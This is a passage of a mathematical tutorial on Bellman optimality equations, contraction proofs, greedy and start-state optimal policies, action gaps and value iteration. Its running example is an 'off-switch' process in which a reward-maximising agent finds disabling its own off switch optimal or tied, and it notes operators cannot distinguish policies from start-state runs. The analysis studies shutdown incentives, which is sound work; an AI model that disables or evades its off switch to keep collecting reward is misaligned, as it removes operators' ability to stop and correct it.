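Substituting the second identity into the first gives the equation for $V^*$, and substituting the first into the second gives the equation for $Q^*$. If transitions are random, the equations use the average value of the possible next states instead of the value of the single next state.

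Bellman derived equations of this type from his principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision is, he wrote, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state it leads to. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if a better continuation existed, swapping it in would improve the whole plan. For example, "disable, stop" can't be the best plan from Start. Once the agent is in Working, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, so continuing instead of stopping raises the return from Start by $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The argument only covers states that the plan reaches, and it needs $\gamma > 0$, because at $\gamma = 0$ the continuation has no effect on the return.

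To derive the equations, suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It receives $r(s,a)$ and moves to $f(s,a)$, where its options don't depend on how it got there. The most it can collect from there is $V^*(f(s,a))$, which is discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ because it starts one step later. Therefore $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(f(s,a))$. Every plan starts with some action, so $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$.

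This derivation has a gap because it joins a first action to a policy that is best from the next state, and the joined plan may choose a different action when the agent returns to $s$. Suppose Working had a third action, "rest", with reward 0, that led back to Working. The optimal value of resting would be $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which the agent gets by resting once and then always continuing. No unchanging deterministic policy rests exactly once. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) use a joined plan of this kind in their proof in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, and cite a textbook theorem showing that such plans do no better than unchanging policies. We can avoid the gap by starting from the equations, showing first that they have exactly one solution and then that this solution is the highest achievable value.

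### Solving the off-switch example by hand

The off-switch example has five state-action pairs and so five equations. It is easiest to begin with the absorbing state and work backwards, at $\gamma = 0.9$:

- For "stay" in Off, $Q^* = 0 + 0.9\,Q^*$, so $Q^* = 0$.
- For "serve", $Q^* = 4 + 0.9 \times 0 = 4$.
- For "stop", $Q^* = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$.
- For "continue", call the unknown $x$. Then $x = 1 + 0.9\max(x, 0)$. If $x$ were negative, the maximum would be 0 and $x$ would be 1, a contradiction. So $x = 1 + 0.9x$, and $x = 10$.
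- For "disable", $Q^* = 0 + 0.9\max(10, 0) = 9$.

The optimal values are therefore 9 for Start, 10 for Working and 0 for Off, which agrees with the table of policies.

The equation for "continue" needed an argument by cases because of the maximum. The maximum also makes the equations nonlinear, so the matrix inverse that gives the value of a fixed policy can't solve them. In a larger process, every state with two actions can double the number of cases, and going through them all amounts to listing the policies again. Value iteration avoids this by applying the equations repeatedly to a guess. Nonlinear equations can also have several solutions or none. For example, $x = x^2$ has two solutions and $x = x^2 + 1$ has no real solution. Finding one solution therefore doesn't show, in general, that it is the only one.

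### The contraction proof

Let $T$ be the operation that takes any table $Q$, right or wrong, and puts it into the right-hand side of the equation:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(f(s,a),a').$$

$T$ is the Bellman optimality operator. A table solves the optimality equation exactly when $TQ = Q$, that is, when it is a fixed point of $T$. Write $\|Q_1 - Q_2\|$ for the largest difference between two tables, in absolute value, over all state-action pairs. The claim is that

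$$\|TQ_1 - TQ_2\| \le \gamma\, \|Q_1 - Q_2\|.$$

The proof uses the fact that if two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most $d$. Let $a$ be the position of the largest entry of $u$. Then $\max u = u(a) \le v(a) + d \le \max v + d$. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives $\max v \le \max u + d$.

Now let $d = \|Q_1 - Q_2\|$, take any pair $(s,a)$, and write $s' = f(s,a)$. Both tables have the same reward and the same next state, so the rewards cancel:

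$$(TQ_1)(s,a) - (TQ_2)(s,a) = \gamma\,\Big[\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q_2(s',a')\Big].$$

The entries of the two tables at $s'$ differ by at most $d$, so by the fact about maxima the bracket is at most $d$ in absolute value, and the left-hand side is at most $\gamma d$ in absolute value. This holds for every pair $(s,a)$, which proves the claim. Chen and colleagues use the same inequality for maxima to prove the claim for random transitions. The proof also works for the operator on state values, $(TV)(s) = \max_a [r(s,a) + \gamma V(f(s,a))]$.

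Applying $T$ must shrink the largest difference between two tables, but the difference in a single entry can grow. Suppose a table agrees with $Q^*$ in the off-switch example except that it has 20 for "continue", where the correct value is 10. Applying $T$ changes this entry to $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$ and the entry for "disable" to $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The largest error is multiplied by $\gamma$, falling from 10 to 9, but the error for "disable" rises from 0 to 9.

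An operation that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly to any starting table produces tables that converge to that point. If $T$ had two fixed points at distance $d$, applying $T$ would leave both unchanged, so $d \le \gamma d$, which forces $d = 0$. To show that a fixed point exists, start with any table $Q_0$ and apply $T$ repeatedly. The $k$-th change is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial change $\|TQ_0 - Q_0\|$, so the sizes of the changes have a finite sum and each entry converges. The table of limits is a fixed point because the changes that $T$ makes shrink to zero.

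Bertsekas, in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, traces the theory of discounted problems to work by Bellman and Shapley in the 1950s, and the use of contractions to Denardo in 1967. Researchers have since formalized parts of this theory in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) uses the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant to prove that there is a policy that is optimal from every state if the discount factor is below 1. *TorchLean* (2026) includes the contraction property among its theorems in Lean, another proof assistant.

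### The solution is the highest achievable value

So far, the fixed point is only the solution of an equation. It remains to show that no agent can collect more and that some policy collects exactly this much. Let $\hat V$ be the solution of the equation for state values. Since $\hat V(s)$ is a maximum over actions, it is at least as large as the term for each single action:

$$\hat V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat V(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

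Take any path $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ and apply this inequality at each state in turn. After $m$ steps,

$$\hat V(s_0) \ge r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + \gamma^{m-1} r(s_{m-1},a_{m-1}) + \gamma^m \hat V(s_m).$$

As $m$ grows, the last term goes to zero and the rest converges to the path's return. So no path from $s_0$ has a return above $\hat V(s_0)$.

This argument holds however the agent chooses its actions. In a deterministic process, a deterministic policy that uses the whole history still produces a single path from a given start. A randomised policy produces a probability distribution over paths, and its expected return is an average of numbers that are all at most $\hat V(s_0)$, so it is also at most $\hat V(s_0)$. In the off-switch example, no history-dependent or randomised policy can have an expected return above 9. An agent that disables the switch, continues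 for nine steps and then stops has a return of 5.51, while one that tosses a fair coin between serving and disabling, and continues whenever it disables, has an expected return of $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 9 = 6.5$.

For the other half, let $\pi$ be a policy that takes an action attaining the maximum in the equation in each state. Along the path of $\pi$, every inequality above becomes an equality, so $V^\pi(s_0) = \hat V(s_0)$. Since $s_0$ was arbitrary, this same policy attains $\hat V$ from every state. Hence $\hat V = V^*$, and $\pi$, which is greedy with respect to $Q^*$, is optimal.

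Random transitions make the first half harder, because the actions of a history-dependent policy can then vary with past outcomes. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, handles this by noting that what remains of a strategy after its first step is itself a strategy, so any upper bound on the value of all strategies also applies to the remainder. Applying the operator to that bound gives a new upper bound, and repeating this brings the bound down to the fixed point. Light's strategies choose a definite action for each history. Jamieson's *CSE 542* lecture slides sketch a proof that also allows randomly chosen actions, by averaging over them. The proof in *MDP Basics* compares only policies whose actions depend on the current state alone, and relies on a separate theorem for other policies.

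### Where the proof needs its assumptions

The inequality for $\hat V$ requires the reward and the next state to depend only on the current state and action. This isn't true in the faulty model that merges Start and Working into a single state On, where an agent that randomises or remembers its past can beat the best deterministic policy. So if an agent with a memory outperforms the calculated optimum, the modeller probably left something out of the state.

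The last term, $\gamma^m \hat V(s_m)$, goes to zero because a table with finitely many entries is bounded. With infinitely many states, the term may not go to zero. Suppose the states are $0, 1, 2, \dots$ and the only action leads from $n$ to $n+1$ with reward 0. Every state is then worth 0, but $V(n) = c/\gamma^n$ solves the equation $V(n) = \gamma V(n+1)$ for any number $c$. The solutions with $c \neq 0$ are spurious and unbounded. Light excludes them by considering only bounded functions.

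With infinitely many actions, the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation may not exist. For example, if action $n$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/n$ and ends the process, the agent can get a reward arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to 1. The equation still holds if the supremum (the least upper bound) replaces the maximum, but no policy is optimal in this example.

### What goes wrong without discounting

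The proof uses $\gamma < 1$ to show that two solutions can't differ, to show that repeated application settles down, and to get rid of the last term in the inequality for paths. At $\gamma = 1$ all of these steps fail, and the off-switch example shows what can happen instead. The equation for Off becomes $V = V$, which any number solves, so let us set its value to 0 by hand. If continuing has reward $c$, the equation for Working is then

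$$V(\text{Working}) = \max\big(c + V(\text{Working}),\; 0\big).$$

With $c = 1$, as in the original example, no finite number solves it, because $1 + V$ is always larger than $V$. This is reasonable, since an agent that continues forever collects an infinite total. (The average reward per step is still finite, and has an optimality equation of its own.)

With $c = 0$, every non-negative number solves the equation, although the true value of Working is 0 because the agent can't collect anything there. A wrong solution can lead to a wrong decision. If a table has 7 for Working, disabling the switch appears to be worth 7, while serving is worth 4. An agent that acts on this table disables the switch and collects nothing, when it could have collected 4 by serving. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) warns of this problem for tasks specified in temporal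 logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit this place again and again". It sets the value to 0 in every group of states that the agent never leaves and that contains no reward. Working is such a group if the agent always continues.

Without discounting, even the value of a suboptimal policy can solve the Bellman optimality equation. Bertsekas (2015), in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, gives an example in which an agent tries to minimise its total cost. It can stay where it is at no cost or move to a terminal state at a cost of 1. Its equation is $J = \min(J, 1)$, where $J$ is the lowest achievable cost, and every number from 0 to 1 solves it. The true minimum is 0, which the agent achieves by staying put. But the policy of moving to the terminal state has a cost of 1, which also solves the equation. With discounting, any policy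 whose value solves the equation in every state is optimal. Bertsekas also notes that if no cost is negative, the true optimum is the smallest non-negative solution.

A finite horizon restores uniqueness without any discounting. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest total reward from $s$ with $k$ steps left, and set $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + V_{k-1}(f(s,a)) \,\big].$$

With a finite horizon, the right-hand side of each equation contains only values from the previous round, so the equations have exactly one solution once each state is given a value at the end of the run. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states this uniqueness result alongside the one for discounted processes. In the original off-switch example, $V_k(\text{Working}) = k$ and $V_k(\text{Start}) = \max(4, k-1)$, so serving and disabling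 tie when five steps remain.

Uniqueness also returns if every policy eventually reaches a terminal state of value 0. In a finite process, every path then reaches one within a bounded number of steps. Substituting the equation into itself that many times leaves a maximum over sums of rewards, with no unknown values. This would apply to an agent whose battery runs down as it works, provided that the state records the charge, but not to the off-switch example, where the agent can continue forever.

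A weaker condition is often enough. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) requires that at least one policy terminates from every state, and that every policy that doesn't has a value of minus infinity from at least one state. Setting $c = -1$ in the equation for Working meets this condition, because an agent that continues forever then loses 1 at every step. The equation becomes $V = \max(-1 + V, 0)$, and its only solution is 0. A small penalty for each step therefore rules out the spurious solutions, but it also changes the agent's objective.

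### How far a guess can be from the solution

People who compute values usually have an approximate solution and want to know how good it is. They can't measure its distance to $V^*$ without knowing $V^*$, but they can substitute it into the equation. Let $\delta$ be the largest violation over all states, $\delta = \|V - TV\|$, which is called the Bellman residual. Then

$$\|V - V^*\| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

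By the triangle inequality, $\|V - V^*\| \le \|V - TV\| + \|TV - V^*\|$. The first term on the right is $\delta$. Since $V^* = TV^*$, the second is $\|TV - TV^*\|$, which is at most $\gamma\|V - V^*\|$. So $\|V - V^*\| \le \delta + \gamma\|V - V^*\|$, and rearranging gives the bound. The same reasoning shows that the error is at least $\delta/(1+\gamma)$. Belomestny and colleagues state the corresponding inequality for the values of a fixed policy, and one in the other direction.

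At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy "serve, continue" has values $(4, 10, 0)$ in Start, Working and Off. If we use these as a guess for the optimal values, the equation holds in Working, since $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and in Off. In Start the right-hand side is $\max(4,\, 0.9 \times 10) = 9$, so the violation is 5. The bound allows an error of up to $5/0.1 = 50$, but the true error is 5.

The bound is loose here because the mistake is in a state that no path returns to. If we add 50 to every correct value instead, the guess is $(59, 60, 50)$. The right-hand sides are 54, 55 and 45, so the largest violation is again 5, but this time the error really is 50. A residual of 5 is therefore compatible with either error, and nobody could replace the bound with a smaller one that depends only on $\delta$ and $\gamma$. (The second guess would still do for choosing actions, because, as Lee points out, adding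 a constant to $Q^*$ doesn't change the order of the actions.)

The residual has to cover every state, including those the agent never visits. The policy "serve, stop" has values $(4, 0, 0)$. An evaluator who checks only the states on the policy's path from Start finds no violation, because the right-hand side is $\max(4,\, 0.9 \times 0) = 4$ in Start and 0 in Off. They might conclude that the optimal value of Start is 4, when it is 9. The violation is in Working, where the right-hand side is $\max(1, 0) = 1$ but the table has 0. Including Working makes the residual 1 and the bound 10, which is exactly the error in Working.

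## Reading off the optimal policies and checking a claimed one

Once we have $Q^*$, we can find an optimal policy by comparing the actions in each state and choosing the one with the highest value. In the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$, disabling the switch has value 9 and serving has value 4, so we choose to disable. Continuing has value 10 and stopping has value 0, so we then choose to continue. By the following theorem, the same comparison also finds any other optimal policies.

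### The greedy policy theorem

A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal in every state if and only if

$$Q^*(s,\pi(s)) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

In other words, the optimal policies are exactly the greedy policies for $Q^*$. Lee gives a short proof that also works for random transitions.

The proof that $V^*$ is the highest achievable value also shows that a policy that takes a maximising action in every state achieves $V^*$ from every state, so the policy is optimal.

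For the converse, suppose that $\pi$ is optimal in every state, so that $V^\pi = V^*$. Replacing $V^\pi$ by $V^*$ on both sides of the policy's own Bellman equation gives

$$V^*(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\, V^*(f(s,\pi(s))).$$

The right-hand side is $Q^*(s,\pi(s))$, and the left-hand side is the highest entry of $Q^*$ in $s$. So $\pi(s)$ is a maximising action.

(The textbook *Dynamic Programming: Finite States* (2024) uses the name "Bellman's principle of optimality" for this theorem. Bellman's own principle was the related statement about what remains of an optimal plan after its first decision.)

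With finitely many actions, every state has a maximising action, so an optimal deterministic policy exists. This isn't obvious from the definition, which requires one policy to be best in every state at once. At $\gamma = 0.5$, continuing forever in Working is worth 2, and disabling the switch first and then continuing forever is worth 1. The policy "serve, stop" therefore has values 4 in Start and 0 in Working, while "disable, continue" has values 1 and 2. Each has the higher value in one state, so neither would be optimal if they were the only two policies. Combining the better action from each gives "serve, continue", which has values 4 and 2.

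### Ties between optimal actions

$V^*$ is unique, but several policies can achieve it. At $\gamma = 0.8$, continuing in Working is worth $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ and stopping is worth 0, so every optimal policy continues there. Disabling the switch is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, the same as serving. The optimal policies are therefore "serve, continue" and "disable, continue". An agent following the first is off after one step, while an agent following the second disables its off switch and runs forever. Reward maximisation at $\gamma = 0.8$ therefore permits the agent to disable the switch but does not require it.

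Every optimal deterministic policy chooses one of the tied optimal actions in each state, and every such set of choices gives an optimal policy. The choices are independent, so the number of optimal policies is the product of the numbers of tied actions in each state. Ten states with two tied actions each give $2^{10} = 1024$ optimal policies, all with the same value function. If two policies are optimal, so is any policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. No reward function can therefore make "serve, stop" and "disable, continue" the only optimal policies, because "serve, continue" and "disable, stop" would be optimal too.

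Randomising between tied actions does not lower the return either. Under a randomised policy that is optimal from the next step on, the value of a state $s$ is an average of entries of $Q^*$, none of which exceeds $V^*(s)$. The average equals $V^*(s)$ only if every action with positive probability attains the maximum. So a randomised policy is optimal exactly when it never takes a non-optimal action. At $\gamma = 0.8$, an agent can toss a coin in Start and continue whenever it reaches Working. Half of its runs then end in Off and half go on forever, but the return is 4 in every run. At $\gamma = 0.9$ there is no tie, and an agent that serves in 1% of its runs has an expected return of 8.95 instead of the optimal 9.

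When two actions are tied, a program still has to return one, and its choice can depend on details nobody thought about. Many programs take the first maximum in the list, so with actions in alphabetical order the agent disables the switch. Rounding can also break the tie. In double-precision arithmetic, $0.8 \times 1/(1-0.8)$ comes out as 4.000000000000001, which makes disabling look strictly better. A program that starts from a table of zeros and applies the Bellman operator finitely many times instead gets a value slightly below 4, at least until rounding interferes, so its agent serves. It is better to report all actions within a small tolerance of the maximum as possibly tied.

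The theorem assumes that the agent has no goal or restriction apart from its return. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes a deterministic process with two states in which a constraint limits a second running total, averaged over the starting states. The best policy there depends on where the agent is likely to start, and usually has to be random. A constraint has a similar effect in the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the operators let the agent disable the switch in at most 10% of its runs. The best policy from Start disables it in exactly 10% of runs, for an expected return of $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.5$. A deterministic policy that respects the limit never disables the switch and has a return of only 4. Without the constraint, mixing these two actions would be suboptimal because they aren't tied.

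### Optimal everywhere or only from the start

At $\gamma = 0.5$, "serve, continue" and "serve, stop" both earn 4 from Start, and no policy earns more. Only "serve, continue" is optimal, because it earns 2 from Working, while "serve, stop" earns 0 from there. "Serve, stop" is start-state optimal because it achieves $V^*$ at the starting state, but it does not achieve $V^*$ in every state.

To see exactly which policies are start-state optimal, take any path $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ and compare its return with $V^*(s_0)$. The calculation behind the performance difference lemma, with an optimal policy as the old policy, gives

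$$V^*(s_0) - \text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \,\big].$$

Each bracket is the value lost by taking one action instead of the best action in the same state, so it is never negative. If $\gamma > 0$, the total loss along the path is zero exactly when every action on it is optimal. A policy is therefore start-state optimal if and only if it takes optimal actions in the states it visits from the start, whatever it does in other states. Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming: From Local Optimality to Global Optimality*, prove the counterpart for random transitions, that a policy optimal at one state is also optimal at the states it can reach from there.

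If we choose the action in each state from any optimal policy, the resulting policy is also optimal, but this can fail for start-state optimal policies. At $\gamma = 0.8$, "serve, stop" and "disable, continue" both earn 4 from Start, but "disable, stop", which combines an action from each, earns 0.

Authors use "optimal" differently, so it helps to check which property a theorem is about. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a policy "optimal" if it is best for a given distribution of starting states, and "uniformly optimal" if it is best for every such distribution. Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality with subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires players to play well even in parts of the game they never reach.

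The difference matters when a system ends up in an unexpected state. Suppose that at $\gamma = 0.5$ a fault disables the off switch before the agent has acted, which puts the agent in Working. Under "serve, continue" it runs indefinitely, and under "serve, stop" it shuts itself down. The operators might well prefer the second, although it gives a lower return from Working. But they can't find out which policy they have by watching any number of runs from Start, because the two policies behave identically there. Training that only measures the return from Start can't distinguish them either. An argument that "the optimal policy keeps running" is correct here for policies that are optimal everywhere, but it doesn't apply to a system selected only for its return from Start.

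Including Working among the starting states removes the ambiguity. If 1% of runs begin there, "serve, continue" has an average return of $0.99 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 2 = 3.98$, and "serve, stop" has 3.96. Grand-Clément notes that, in general, a policy that is best for a start distribution giving every state positive probability is optimal from every state. But the difference here is 0.02, which a learning program with noisy returns could easily miss.

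Policy gradient methods can run into this problem because they adjust a policy's parameters to raise its average return over a distribution of starting states. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that even a policy that maximises this average may not be optimal in all states. Stachurski and colleagues study when optimality from a single starting state implies optimality from every state. Their main sufficient condition is, roughly, that the policy can get from any state to any other. In a finite deterministic process, this means that the policy runs through all the states in one cycle. No process with a permanent shutdown can satisfy this condition, including the off-switch example, where no action leaves Off.

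### Checking a policy with one-step deviations

Someone who claims that a policy is optimal may not be able to show how they found it, and the checker may not have $Q^*$. Fortunately the policy's own values are enough:

1. Solve the policy's Bellman equations to get $V^\pi$.
2. For every state and every available action, compute the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(f(s,a)) - V^\pi(s)$.
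3. If any advantage is positive, reject the policy. If none is, accept it as optimal in every state.

Rejecting $\pi$ is justified when some action has a positive advantage, because a policy that switches to that action does strictly better in that state. Accepting $\pi$ is harder to justify, because the test only checks single departures from $\pi$, and another policy might depart from it at every step. By the performance difference lemma, the other policy's total gain over $\pi$ is the discounted sum of the advantages $A^\pi$ along the other policy's path. If no advantage is positive, neither is the sum, so no policy does better than $\pi$ from any state. Belomestny and colleagues state the same criterion in terms of the Bellman optimality equation, which a policy's own value function solves if and only if the policy is optimal. Game theorists call the idea the one-shot deviation principle.

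These are the advantages for all four policies of the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$. "Stay" in Off always has advantage 0.

| Policy | serve | disable | continue | stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disable, continue | −5 | 0 | 0 | −10 | optimal |
| serve, continue | 0 | 5 | 0 | −10 | rejected |
| serve, stop | 0 | −4 | 1 | 0 | rejected |
| disable, stop | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | rejected |

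The policy "disable, continue" has value 9 in Start and 10 in Working. Serving in Start would lower the value to 4, and stopping in Working would lower it to 0. Neither change helps, so the policy is optimal. "Serve, continue" is not optimal, because disabling the switch has advantage 5.

For "serve, stop", the only positive advantage is in Working, which the policy never visits from Start. The test therefore has to cover every state, as with the Bellman residual.

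The test checks for optimality everywhere, so it also rejects policies that are only start-state optimal. At $\gamma = 0.5$, "serve, stop" again has values 4 and 0, and continuing has advantage 1, so the test rejects the policy even though no policy earns more than 4 from Start. To check whether a rejected policy is start-state optimal, one can improve it until it passes the test and then compare the two policies' values at Start. Here, changing "stop" to "continue" raises the value of Working to 2. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 and serving is worth 4, so the new policy passes. The value of Start is still 4, so the original policy was start-state optimal.

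In a process with 50 states and two actions in each, the test requires solving 50 linear equations and computing 100 advantages, while a direct comparison would involve $2^{50}$ policies. The test depends on discounting. In Bertsekas's undiscounted example, staying put is free and moving to the terminal state costs 1. The policy of moving at once passes the test because staying for one step and then moving still costs 1, but it isn't optimal, since staying forever costs nothing. With $\gamma < 1$ and finitely many states, the test can't miss a better policy in this way.

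### Acting on an approximate Q-function

An agent usually has only an estimate $\hat Q$ of $Q^*$ and acts greedily on it. Whether errors in $\hat Q$ change the agent's behaviour depends on the action gap, the difference in $Q^*$ between the best action in a state and the best non-optimal action. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap is $9 - 4 = 5$ in Start and $10 - 0 = 10$ in Working. Off has only one action, so it has no gap.

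Errors smaller than half the gap can't make a non-optimal action look best. Let $g$ be the gap, $a^*$ an optimal action and $b$ a non-optimal one, and suppose that both estimates are off by less than $g/2$. Then

$$\hat Q(s,a^*) > Q^*(s,a^*) - \tfrac{g}{2} \ge Q^*(s,b) + \tfrac{g}{2} > \hat Q(s,b).$$

At Start, half the gap between the two Q-values is 2.5. If the estimates are 6.4 for serving and 6.6 for disabling, both are wrong by 2.4 and the agent still disables the switch. If they are 6.6 for serving and 6.4 for disabling, both are wrong by 2.6 and the agent serves. Larger errors don't change the choice if they shift both estimates in the same direction by similar amounts, because only the difference between the errors affects the comparison.

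Some papers, such as *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026), define the gap as the difference between the two highest entries, tied or not, so it is zero exactly at a tie. Under this definition, a state where all the actions are tied has zero gap but tolerates any error, since every choice is optimal. The states most sensitive to error are those close to a tie. At $\gamma = 0.81$, disabling the switch is worth about 4.26 and serving is worth 4, so half the gap is only 0.13. An agent that gets this comparison wrong serves instead of disabling its off switch, but loses just 6% of its return. A small loss in return is therefore no evidence that two agents behave alike.

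Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, make a similar point about tasks with a goal. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the best policy reaches it on the 50th action. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that policy's return is about 0.006. A policy that never reaches the goal fails the task completely, but its return is only about 0.006 below the optimum.

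Their paper also bounds the loss. Suppose every entry of $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, and let $b$ be the action that the agent takes in state $s$. It looked at least as good as an optimal action $a^*$, so

$$Q^*(s,b) \ge \hat Q(s,b) - \varepsilon \ge \hat Q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon = V^*(s) - 2\varepsilon.$$

Each action therefore costs at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best one. Substituting this into the formula for the loss along a path, with $\hat\pi$ as the agent's greedy policy, gives

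$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma\, 2\varepsilon + \gamma^2\, 2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee reach the same result by looking at the state with the largest loss. If the agent instead has an estimate of $V^*$ and knows the rewards and transitions exactly, the bound improves to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the bound for an estimate of $V^\pi$.

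An agent can lose the full amount if it repeats the same mistake forever. In an example adapted from Li (2022), *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 0, or move to state B for a reward of 1 and then receive 1 at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving is worth 10, and staying for one step and then moving is worth 9. Suppose the agent estimates both at 9.5, an error of 0.5, and breaks the tie by staying. It then faces the same choice with the same estimates, so it stays again at every step and never collects a reward. The loss is 10, which equals $2 \times 0.5/0.1$.

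In the off-switch example the bound is very loose. When the estimates for Start are 6.4 and 6.6, and the others are correct, $\varepsilon = 2.4$ and the bound is 48, but the true loss is 0. When the two estimates are swapped, the bound is 52 and the true loss is 5. No policy can lose more than 10 from any state, so neither bound is informative. The bound is loose because the agent can make its mistake in Start only once, and in Working the gap is too large for errors of this size to matter.

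The size of the gaps also explains why the bound becomes pessimistic as estimates improve. Li remarks that a worst case needs a gap that shrinks with the error, whereas a real task has fixed gaps. In the process with states A and B, any error below 0.5 gives zero loss. Farahmand observed a more gradual effect in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, using a chain of 500 states with random transitions and $\gamma = 0.95$. After $k$ rounds of value iteration, the error in the Q-function shrank like $\gamma^k$, but the loss of the greedy policy shrank roughly like $\gamma^{1.85k}$. After 50 rounds, these factors are about 0.08 and 0.009.

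Farahmand's theorem for two actions assumes that few states have small gaps. Among the states that an optimal policy visits in the long run, the fraction with a gap between 0 and $t$ must be at most a constant times $t^\zeta$. The loss is then at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$, so with $\zeta = 1$, halving the error divides the bound by four. But the constant also depends on how often the agent visits states that are rare under the optimal policy, and it can be infinite. This happens in the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$, where an optimal agent leaves Start after one step and never returns. Kolomeytsev proves a related bound for finite horizons and constructs a one-step problem in which its exponent can't be improved. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the Bellman operator so that the gaps grow while the optimal policy stays optimal. Greedy policies performed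 considerably better in its experiments as a result.

Since $\varepsilon$ depends on the unknown $Q^*$, Singh and Yee suggest replacing it with the residual bound $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the Bellman residual of $\hat Q$. The loss is then at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $200\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The highest entry in the agent's table cannot replace this calculation, because taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 4 and each estimate is independently 3 or 5 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 4.5. Lee (2026) studies this effect in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*.

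If the rewards and transitions are available, it is better to evaluate the greedy policy and run the one-step test on it than to rely on the error bound. For the estimates 6.4 and 6.6, the greedy policy is "disable, continue". No action has a positive advantage under this policy, so its loss is zero, whereas the error bound only guarantees a loss of at most 48.

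## Computing optimal action values, from a model or from experience

We can use the one-step test to confirm or reject a policy, but we have to find a candidate first. If we know the rewards and transitions, we can calculate one, which Chen and colleagues call planning. If we don't, an agent can estimate the action values from the outcomes of its own actions. Most of the methods below, with or without a model, apply the Bellman optimality equation repeatedly.

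### Backward induction and value iteration

Backward induction solves the finite-horizon equations in order of the number of steps left, starting from zero, and records the best action in each state for each number of steps left. With $H$ steps, it evaluates each state-action pair $H$ times, and the result is exact.

Value iteration applies the same step to an endless discounted process:

1. Choose any table $Q_0$, for example all zeros.
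2. Compute $Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(f(s,a),a')$ for every state and action.
3. Repeat until the largest change is small enough, then act greedily on the last table.

In the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from zeros, the entry for "serve" is 4 from the first update on, and "stop" and "stay" remain at 0. The other two entries grow slowly:

| Updates | disable | continue | Greedy action in Start |
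|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | serve |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.900 | serve |
| 3 | 1.710 | 2.710 | serve |
| 4 | 2.439 | 3.439 | serve |
| 5 | 3.095 | 4.095 | serve |
| 6 | 3.686 | 4.686 | serve |
| 7 | 4.217 | 5.217 | disable |
| 20 | 7.784 | 8.784 | disable |
| 66 | 8.990 | 9.990 | disable |

At the seventh update, the greedy action in Start changes to "disable" and does not change again. The estimated value of Working is then 5.217, about half its true value of 10.

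When value iteration starts from zeros, $Q_k$ contains the optimal values of a process that ends after $k$ steps. An agent with six discounted steps left should therefore serve, but with seven left it should disable the switch.

Since each update shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, we can say in advance how many updates are enough. Chen and colleagues give the bound

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{\|Q_0 - Q^*\|}{\varepsilon}$$

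for an error of at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is about 69 updates, and the example needs 66. Someone who only wants to know what to do in Start could have stopped after seven, if they had some way of knowing that.

### Why the policy can be right before the values

In *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, Lee explains this early success by splitting the error of a table into two parts. One part is the same for every entry, so only the other can change the order of the actions and thus the greedy policy.

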